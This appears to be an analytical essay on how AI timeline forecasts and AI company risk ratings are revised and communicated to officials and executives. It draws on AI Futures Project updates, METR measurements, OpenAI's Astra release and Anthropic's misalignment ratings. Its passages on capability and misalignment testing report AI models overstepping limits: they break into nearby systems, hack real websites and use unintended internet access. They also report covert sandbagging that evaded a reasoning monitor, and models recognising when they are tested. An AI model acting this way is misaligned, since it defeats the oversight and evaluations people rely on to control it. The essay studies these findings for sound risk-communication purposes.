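| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Automated Coder in mid-2030, previously early 2032 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons; the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 | Three methods of extrapolation gave similar dates |
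| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, previously about the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, previously about 2030 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing |

"AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Automated Coder" is the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. "Superhuman AI Researcher" is the point at which it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Because a column can include forecasts for different milestones, an official who read it as one series would mistake a change of milestone for a revised date. In April the median AGI forecasts also moved about a year and a half earlier.

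The condition changed too. Until August 2026 the forecasters had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. They then decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. That change alone can make a forecast look more alarming. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2028 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely:

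0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

Dropping the possibility of a slowdown raises the published figure from 45% to 60%, although the forecaster has learned nothing about AI.

### The reasons for moving

Kokotajlo moved his date later in August 2025 although AI progress was speeding up. He broadly agreed with Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which reported that the length of task AI could complete had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought there were good arguments for much faster progress, but larger training runs had not produced a very large jump. Forecasters should update on how the evidence compares with what they expected, so faster progress can be a reason for later dates if they expected it to be faster still.

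By April 2026 the comparison had reversed. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also relaxed a requirement that is harder to measure. He had thought AI would need to complete tasks lasting three years, 80% of the time, to replace a company's programmers, and now he thought one year would do. On a steady trend that change is worth:

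log₂(3) × 4 months ≈ 6 months

About a third of the roughly year-and-a-half shift in his forecast could have come from making the milestone easier to reach, which he did because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Press readers and officials are likely to assume that a forecast date changed because of measurements.

In August the project used a more direct method, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, took Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubled a programmer's speed, assumed that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and put the Automated Coder at twenty times normal speed. The gain had to grow from 1 to 19:

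log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

They derived a doubling time of 3.5 months from Anthropic's staff surveys, which would give about 15 months and a date in late 2027. They described their timelines as only slightly shorter, which was fair given how wide their ranges were. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070, so moving his median by half a year was a small change to his forecast.

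The November revision was larger. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned this into a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times:

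1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's more aggressive settings. All of them now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. They gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

A surprise of that size can mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was. If METR's method would wrongly show such a speed-up one time in ten, and the model's 4% was a fair starting point, the chance that the speed-up is real is:

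0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10) ≈ 29%

If the method is wrong one time in fifty, the answer is about 68%. The forecasters concluded that their model was at fault, though they could not determine why. They had other reasons for this conclusion, including several simple extrapolations that gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But the speed-up estimate, staff reports of their own productivity and the figures on automated tasks all come from inside Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than the same agreement among separate companies would be.

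Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark-based forecasts overstate how well AI handles messy work. He reports that on OpenAI's internal tasks, the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but thinks people should have moved their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their own acceleration.

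### How others reported the changes

In January 2026 The Guardian said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story that also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying that his timeline had already extended past 2027 when AI 2027 was published and was now "a bit longer still".

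The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several outlets, including both of these, had compared its old most likely year with a median from the new model. Some had also implied that the team was confident about 2027. Reporters also wrongly attributed to Kokotajlo the dates that the project's website displayed by default, which were based on Lifland's assumptions. A reader who compared the 2027 in the title with Lifland's 2035 would see a delay of eight years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

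The reporters were careless, but the forecasters admitted that they had not reported their old medians or new most likely year "very prominently". Their November update then repeated part of the mistake. Its title is *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, but the text says "likely" and assumes no deliberate slowdown. In China, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) had a more cautious headline, which said that a former OpenAI researcher had changed his story and that a superhuman AI researcher "may" come next year. The article included the slowdown condition and told readers that METR's 80% was a guess and that other assumptions would put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

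In September, Kokotajlo told senators there was an even chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, which matched his August forecast. Six weeks later that estimate was out of date, but people who read only the hearing record would not know that.

### METR's corrected measurement

METR revised a measurement, which is easier to do well than revising a forecast. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, based on a new suite of tasks, and estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In February, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. In March, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* and lowered its estimates for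 recent models by up to 20%, which brought Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours.

Converting both figures into time on the trend shows how little the correction changed. With a doubling every four months:

Correction: log₂(14.5 / 12) × 4 ≈ 1 month  
Interval: log₂(98 / 6) × 4 ≈ 16 months

Anyone who had quoted "14.5 hours" without the interval had to retract that number, though the interval itself barely changed. METR said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its November estimate for Anthropic uses combined benchmark scores instead. Kokotajlo and Lifland now give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to replace them.

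### When changing a forecast is a good sign

Sound forecasters change their probabilities when they learn something, but, as with the estimates in the bin Laden debate, they can't expect the next change to go one way. That rule also fixes the total amount of movement to expect. A forecast of p for a yes-or-no event ends at 1 or 0, and because no change predicts the next, the expected sum of the squared changes up to that point is:

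p(1 − p)

For a forecast that starts at 50%, this is 0.25. Suppose a forecaster says 50%, then 40%, then 55%, then 45%. A minister may find this indecisive, but the sum so far is:

(−0.10)² + 0.15² + (−0.10)² = 0.0425

That is about a sixth of the movement to expect before the question closes. The rest has to come later, either gradually or in one jump when the outcome is known. Over many questions, an average total far above p(1 − p) suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news, and one far below it suggests that the forecaster updates too little. A single question shows very little because luck affects the total.

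The rule covers probabilities for a fixed event, and a median date behaves differently. Suppose AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. The median wait is:

ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6 years

A forecaster at the start of 2026 would say mid-2032. A year later, with no AGI and the same view, the forecaster would say mid-2033, and a critic could count that as a delay. The chance of AGI by the end of 2031 would have been 47% at the start of 2026 and would be 41% a year later. That fall is not a bias either, because there was also a 10% chance that the forecast would jump to 100%:

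0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 41% ≈ 47%

This explains only part of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast. His median moved by roughly two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, a period of about nine months, so most of the move was a change of view. His median had earlier stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. Although the date didn't change, he was predicting faster arrival, because the expected wait fell from about four and a half years to two and a half.

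Lifland's record before publication gives more reason for suspicion. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. Five moves in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in sixteen if each direction were equally likely. He had discounted short timelines because he thought people interested in AI were biased towards them, and he may have discounted them too heavily. The pattern is worth asking about, but it doesn't prove a fault, because medians can also drift for innocent reasons.

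A forecast's range should also narrow on average as evidence arrives, but it can widen. AI Futures Project told a reader that widening was most likely when AGI seemed further off, because the uncertainty then spreads over more years.

### What revisions do to trust

The experiments below tested revised forecasts about weather, climate and the pandemic, not AI. Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide whether to close schools for snow after seeing an original forecast and an update. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), they found that changing a forecast lowered trust, but that an inaccurate forecast lowered it more. In an experiment published in 2023, changed forecasts raised trust, perhaps because the change alerted people to the uncertainty. Adding the probability of heavy snow reduced the damage from inaccurate forecasts and improved people's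 decisions.

Those participants soon learned how much snow fell, so they could see when an update had improved the forecast. An official who hears that a forecast for AGI has moved from 2028 to 2030 and back can't yet check it against an outcome, and may judge the forecaster by the changes alone.

Readers also look for a trend in revised forecasts. For *Forecasting forecasts* (2015), Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen showed people an expert's earlier and current estimates. People tended to expect the next estimate to move in the same direction. Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier three times in 2026, so a minister may subtract another year from it, even though Kokotajlo should already have included everything he expects to learn.

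Reversing a forecast does more harm if the original was overconfident. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in projections could raise support for science-based policy at first, but a later reversal could weaken that gain or reduce trust in science. Stressing uncertainty from the start also lowered trust in some contexts. The finding on reversals is consistent with the fan chart experiment, in which people who had seen a range stayed closer to the forecaster after a large miss.

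### Ways of announcing a change

The AI Futures Project has tried most of the available ways to communicate revised forecasts. In April 2026 it planned to publish quarterly updates. Other work delayed the second until mid-August, and the project published the next in November, outside the schedule, because it thought the update was urgent. A schedule stops an announcement from looking like an emergency. It also gives forecasters an occasion to report that nothing has changed, which could weaken the impression of a trend, though nobody in these experiments tested that. A schedule should leave room for unscheduled updates, or officials could spend weeks using a number that its author has abandoned.

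A change log, which lists old and new forecasts with the reasons for each change, is most useful when published with the revision. The project published one in January, after newspapers had made their comparisons, and in 2025 Lifland had to apologise for quietly updating a forecast on its site. Hohle and Teigen's finding is a reason for care, since readers who see a list of dates may expect the trend to continue. The log should use the same milestone, statistic and condition throughout, and state that the next change could go either way. The project made a similar point in April with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

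Forecasters who state a trigger say in advance what evidence would change their forecast and by how much. Kokotajlo came close to this in August, when he wrote that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at about 75% of the pace in AI 2027, and in early 2028 if it continued at 60%. An official could have used that to decide what to monitor. It would have been more useful still if, in August, the forecasters had also published the model's 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up and said what they would conclude from one. They reported the 4% only after the surprise, when readers could no longer tell how they would have treated a disappointing result. Triggers have the best support from the arithmetic because they separate expected movement from a change of mind, but no experiment here tests whether they protect trust.

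Being wrong reduced trust most in the 2020 snow experiment, and grading old forecasts addresses that. In April the project judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in its scenario. In August it said 70–90%, and admitted misses on China's response and on public attention to AI. But it had also removed some old predictions from the calculation and changed how it estimated others, so the two grades are not strictly comparable. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of the predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. One of the forecasters replied that company revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Both could be right, because the average depends on which predictions are included, and this is a larger problem than the changes in method. Grades from an outsider,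 based on a list of questions fixed at publication, would be harder to dispute.

A minister mainly needs to know whether a revised forecast affects a decision. Suppose a safety law would take two years to pass and come into force. In August, Kokotajlo thought there was about a 50% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028, so the law might have been in time. By November, all of the forecasters expected automated AI research to arrive before the law took effect, unless someone slowed development first.

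## Company executives deciding on releases: what "cannot rule out" conveys

Executives at an AI company can hold back a model the same day they decide to, whereas a legislature may need two years to pass a safety law. The executives choose whether to release the model, limit who can use it, or keep it inside the company, where staff using it can still cause harm. They need to know how likely the model is to do serious damage with its safeguards in place. In their published documents, OpenAI and Anthropic usually describe this risk with a level, a phrase or an argument, and seldom with a probability.

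### How test results reach the chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

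At OpenAI, staff test the model and report on its capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The executives appoint the group's members and can decide without the group.

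OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". The safeguards report must assess the remaining risk, but staff can do so in words. The group also considers rival models already in use, so an executive told that a risk is small should ask whether it is small in itself or only adds little to the risk from rival models.

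### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night", after testing an unreleased model called Astra, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It explained this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), then changed its wording in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and again in *Path to Astra* (2026).

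| Date | OpenAI's wording on the Critical level | State of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" | Internal work on Astra paused wherever it fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | "May meet", on "preliminary evidence" | Larger training runs for future versions still on hold |
| 1 September | "Now believe Astra meets" | Largest run restarted; release promised "soon" |
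| 3 September | Astra "reaches" it | Released, with limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities |

Like Kent's "possible", "cannot rule out" is compatible with any probability above zero. An employee could have approved the sentence whether they gave Astra a 3% or a 90% chance of being Critical. An outsider could infer a little more from OpenAI's decision to apply stricter controls. Suppose the controls cost $100 million and would prevent an average loss of $5 billion if Astra was Critical. They would be worth the cost at any probability above 2%, so the outsider could infer that OpenAI's figure was above 2%, but not how far above.

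It can seem odd that OpenAI restricted Astra when it was unsure and released it when it was sure. But the threshold describes what the model can do, and the release depends on the chance of harm, which also depends on the safeguards. With invented numbers:

August: 30% chance that Astra is Critical × 5% chance of severe harm if so = 1.5%  
September: 100% × 1%, with better safeguards = 1%

The wording became more alarming while the risk fell. OpenAI believed something like this had happened, since it judged the new safeguards sufficient, but it published neither of the two probabilities an executive would have to multiply to estimate the risk.

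Reporters can easily confuse capability with risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk", although Critical is a level of capability. Axios also quoted an OpenAI vice president telling reporters that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. OpenAI's written version adds the condition "with the right tools and access".

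### Percentages that are not odds of harm

OpenAI did publish percentages, but they are results of tests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An executive might take this to mean that an attacker has an 8.5% chance. An attacker can try again, though, and if ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

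1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as software that blocks harmful requests. The true chance could therefore be much lower, but nobody can calculate it from the refusal rate alone.

OpenAI also set traps modelled on the July attack on Hugging Face, to see whether a model would break into nearby systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. A model that misbehaves in one test in a hundred would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 such tests without an incident. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and limits, to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

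Capability tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, because better prompting or longer runs might bring out more. A model might also underperform on purpose. When researchers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor caught Sol nearly every time. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI found it generally better behaved than Sol, but the company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. An executive who reads that Astra "does not reach" the High level for improving itself should know that such a finding is less secure than one that a model has crossed a threshold.

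OpenAI used a third kind of wording for biology. Astra scored above the warning level on three of four tests, so OpenAI decided to treat it "precautionarily" as High and said that laboratory studies might change that decision. The decision is about safeguards, so a reader who takes it as a measurement will overestimate OpenAI's certainty.

### "Very low" and "low" at Anthropic

Anthropic uses words to rate the risk itself. The ratings below concern misalignment, meaning an AI acting against its developers' intentions. The exact definition of the risk varied between documents.

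| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | "Very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | "Very low", but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | "Low" |

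Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the October report, which METR reviewed, and Anthropic followed it with the February one. The June rating is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, and thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the July one. Anthropic twice told readers that the risk had risen but kept the same label. If "very low" means anything from 0.01% to 1%, the risk could have grown a hundredfold and still be rated "very low".

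The label changed in Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's arguments pointed to a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The change therefore largely reflected lower analytic confidence, yet it appeared in the label for the size of the risk. An executive who saw only the two labels would think that staff had found the models more dangerous.

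Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of automated AI research, because its best tests no longer registered improvements in the models. This time, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, it left the rating at "low". Rud.is also notes that Anthropic retroactively downgraded one of its chemical and biological ratings after discovering a gap in its safety filters that had lasted eleven months, so anyone who had relied on the old rating had relied on incomplete filters.

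Anthropic does have a formula behind the misalignment rating. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it splits the main part of the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts. For each it multiplies three terms:

risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm × share of the harm that safeguards miss

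For known misalignment the three ratings are "high" (staff have seen it), "low" and "low". Words can't be multiplied, so the answer depends on what "low" means. Measuring harm as a fraction of a catastrophe:

If "low" is 1%: 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%  
If "low" is 10%: 1 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

Anthropic then adds the risks from misalignment that someone causes deliberately and from routes it has not listed. It rates both as "low", so the total could hardly be "very low". thezvi observes that the rating for deliberate misalignment alone makes the total at least "low".

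Many of the ratings also depend on one claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to act against Anthropic's wishes without leaving evidence. If that is wrong, several ratings fail too. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble as reliably as it believes. He points out that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly argues that an earlier "very low" rating went beyond its evidence in places, partly because models may recognise when someone is testing them, though it does not claim that the model was unsafe.

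### Safety cases and the arithmetic of confidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for other dangerous technologies, and AI companies are considering them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one whose main claim is that releasing an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". That claim depends on two others, that the system would not help attackers with conventional attacks and that it poses no new kinds of risk. This is an "inability" argument, that the system is safe because it isn't capable of the harm. A company can't use it for a model it has designated Critical, and would have to argue instead that its controls hold or that the model is trustworthy.

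An executive who reads the main claim also needs to know how much confidence to place in it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to asking how often a weather forecaster's predictions of sun come true. Staff can make a bold claim with little confidence ("no cyber risk") or a modest claim with more confidence ("at most a Z% chance of losses above $X billion"). If the executive hears only the claim, they can't tell whether the team was cautious or reckless in making it.

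Barrett and colleagues think an executive needs the level of confidence and the main remaining doubts. They tried to calculate the confidence for a small piece of the argument with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% sure of each component:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If seven teams each tell the chief executive that they are 95% sure of their part of an argument, and the parts are independent, the whole argument has about a 70% chance of holding (0.95⁷). The executive can therefore come away too confident even if nobody exaggerated.

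Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% on judgements about the future, and a full safety case has far more than seven parts. The required figure is so high because every part must hold, but more than one argument can support the same part. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of failing, both fail only 9% of the time. Companies that combine separate safeguards are relying on this effect. It helps less when the safeguards share a weakness, as they would if several depended on reading the model's reasoning.

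They also propose getting the probabilities for the components from a panel of language models, using a structured process that others can repeat. That makes the numbers easier to check but not necessarily accurate, and the models may simply agree with each other, as they seem to on P(doom). The more useful proposal is for outsiders to search for doubts about the case and for developers to rank those doubts by importance and by the work needed to resolve them.

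For executives with little technical background, Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence visually where possible. A picture could show which of the seven components is weakest. The picture would need testing, because people badly misread some charts of inflation forecasts.

### Finance chiefs and their 80% ranges

Executives can also be too sure of their own forecasts. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey studied forecasts by American finance chiefs in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), using a decade of quarterly surveys. They asked for the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year, a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If the ranges had been well judged, the actual return would have fallen between the low and high figures 80% of the time. Across more than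 13,300 forecasts, it did so 36% of the time.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide. The finance chiefs lowered their worst case when markets were turbulent, but not by enough, and they were least accurate in those periods. Those who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' prospects, and their companies tended to invest and borrow more.

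The sample of 13,300 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because everyone surveyed in a given quarter was forecasting the same return, and one crash could make nearly all of them wrong at once. Finance chiefs also have little reason to be good at predicting share prices. Their overconfidence about their own companies is harder to excuse, and it resembles the overconfidence of the NATO officials, whose 80% judgements were right 55% of the time.

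No one in this study was judging an AI model, so applying its findings to release decisions is an inference. An executive who is told "low risk" has to guess the range, and will probably guess one that is too narrow. If staff give the range, the executive doesn't have to guess it, though aid officials who saw wide intervals treated them much like narrow ones. It may help to ask executives for their own worst case before they read the staff's, and then discuss the difference.

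### Whether a defensible number exists

A chief executive who hears only that a risk "cannot be ruled out" doesn't learn how likely it is. Releasing the model still means acting as though the probability is below some level, just as Obama acted on a judgment about the odds when he ordered the raid on bin Laden's compound. Vague wording also makes it easier to move that level without anyone noticing. Thezvi expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it and the crossing seems harmless.

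The objection to giving a number is that nobody can defend one. There are no records of Critical models in public use from which to calculate it, and Barrett and colleagues struggled to justify high confidence in even part of an argument.

The reply is good enough for the decision of 7 August. Stricter controls were a small burden compared with the possible loss, so OpenAI would have been right to impose them whether the probability of danger was 5% or 90%. A rule of "act unless we can rule it out" works whenever the precautions are a small burden compared with the possible loss. It will work less well as models become too capable for the tests, because staff will be able to rule out less about each new model, and a warning that applies to every model won't help an executive choose between them.

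The decision of 3 September was different because the chief executive was accepting a remaining risk in exchange for large benefits, and the case for release could be different at a 0.1% chance of severe harm than at a 5% chance. Staff can honestly give a range that wide and add which uncertainty, if resolved, would narrow it most. Staff who say they can't give a number have a reason to give a wide range, and the executive should ask whether they would be surprised if the chance were one in a thousand, and then if it were one in twenty.

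Staff can also forecast nearer events that can be checked. On 7 August they could have written down the chance that OpenAI would designate Astra as Critical by 1 September. Because it did, a forecast of 30% would have had a Brier score of 0.49 and a forecast of 90% a score of 0.01, where lower is better. OpenAI decides its own designations, so it would be better to forecast events that outsiders judge, such as whether independent testers find a general way around the safeguards within 90 days of release. After a few dozen such forecasts, a chief executive would have some idea of how often events the staff call "unlikely" happen.

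## Advising or campaigning: the roles AI forecasters take with governments

An executive usually knows who wrote a risk assessment and whom they work for. Ministers and legislators also receive forecasts from outsiders, some of whom want a particular law. In September 2026 several American lawmakers dismissed AI company leaders' warnings about AI because they distrusted the leaders' motives. Most AI forecasters don't run AI companies, but officials can still reasonably ask who pays them and what they want.

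### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. He defines them again in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the opening article of a newsletter series:

- A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. Pielke doubts that many exist, because the people who pay for research expect it to be useful.
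- A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's questions when research can settle them, as many expert committees do.
- An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option.
- An honest broker clarifies the options or adds new ones. Pielke's comparison is a travel website, which shows people what they could do, not what they should do.

Pielke (2007) thinks that democracies need advocates and that scientists have as much right to campaign as anyone else. He objects to the "stealth" advocate, who presses for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter, and warns that this leads people to see science as one more side in a political fight.

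The best role depends on the situation. In Pielke's tornado example, an expert who sees the tornado coming can tell people to take shelter, because everyone wants to survive. In his abortion example, people disagree about values, so facts alone can't settle the policy. AI catastrophe resembles both cases. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but people disagree about how likely it is and about how much wealth, privacy or national advantage to give up to reduce the risk.

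Pielke thinks one person can rarely be an honest broker on a contested subject, and that committees do it better. But *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that he accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) of stealth advocacy, even though governments set it up to inform policy without prescribing it.

### Where AI forecasters fit

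The table places four organisations by what they publish and what they ask for. Yoshua Bengio has two rows because he works in two roles.

| Forecaster | Publishes | Asks governments for | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Surveys of experts and superforecasters | Nothing in the surveys | Science arbiter |
| Epoch AI | Data on AI trends and test scores | Nothing in the data | Science arbiter |
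| METR | Tests of AI models and studies of AI companies | More public disclosure | Science arbiter, and advocate on disclosure |
| AI Futures Project | Scenarios and dated forecasts | Limits on the computing power companies use for AI research | Issue advocate |
| Bengio as chair | Reports on the evidence, without policy recommendations | Nothing specific | Science arbiter |
| Bengio in his own name | Testimony and public statements | Stronger safeguards | Issue advocate |

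None of these forecasters is a full-time honest broker, meaning an adviser who sets out the options open to a government. A forecast of when AI will reach some level doesn't set out those options.

In *Advancing the science of forecasting*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it aims to improve decisions on high-stakes issues and designs forecasting tools with policymakers and nonprofits. Its supporters include Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) records grants of $10.08 million over three years. An earlier pair of grants, worth $6.3 million, supported forecasting, which Open Philanthropy described as a tool to "improve public policy and reduce existential risk". Open Philanthropy also gave $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts through its programme on potential risks from advanced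 AI. These grants total about $17.5 million.

A funder that worries about AI catastrophe pays for forecasts that bear on it. The institute's best defence is that it publishes results that don't help alarmists, such as its finding that people gave far lower probabilities of extinction when they answered in a "1 in X" format. The funder's interests are more likely to affect which questions the institute asks than how the forecasters answer them.

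A company with a stake in the results can also fund Epoch AI's data. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of mathematics problems, and Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a new model's score on it. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder. Readers needed to know about the funding to judge the scores, even though it didn't make the scores wrong.

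METR is a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at the Senate hearing of 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked the companies and the federal government to tell the public more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. METR needs the companies' permission to study unreleased models, which gives it a reason not to offend them. It can reply that anyone else taking these measurements would need the same permission. The disclosure Painter wants would also let outsiders check more of METR's work.

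Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave senators a forecast and a policy in the same statement, so he was an open advocate by Pielke's definition. An advocate who wants urgent action has a motive to give early dates. But Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later for much of 2025, and newspapers used the change to play down their warnings. Moving the dates is good evidence that they weren't choosing dates to suit their cause, though it doesn't show that the later dates are right.

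Yoshua Bengio's roles as campaigner and adviser are hard to keep apart. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Later that year he became chair of the International AI Safety Report. He states his views openly and writes the report with many other experts, but his opinions could still affect what it emphasizes. Readers can't check whether they affected the summary, because rejected comments stay private.

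### Whether an expert can report a probability and stop there

All of these placings assume that an expert can supply facts and leave the values to someone else. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He set aside the easier arguments, such as that scientists choose their problems or have human biases, because an opponent can reply that those choices lie outside the scientific method. His own argument goes:

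1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Anyone would demand much stronger evidence before calling the drug safe than before calling the buckles sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the question that way.

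Philosophers now call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, "inductive risk", a term that Henschen traces to Carl Hempel. Bruce Wavell objects that Rudner's argument covers only hypotheses that people accept for social or medical purposes, not to advance knowledge. His objection doesn't exempt an AI forecaster advising a minister, because the purpose is practical.

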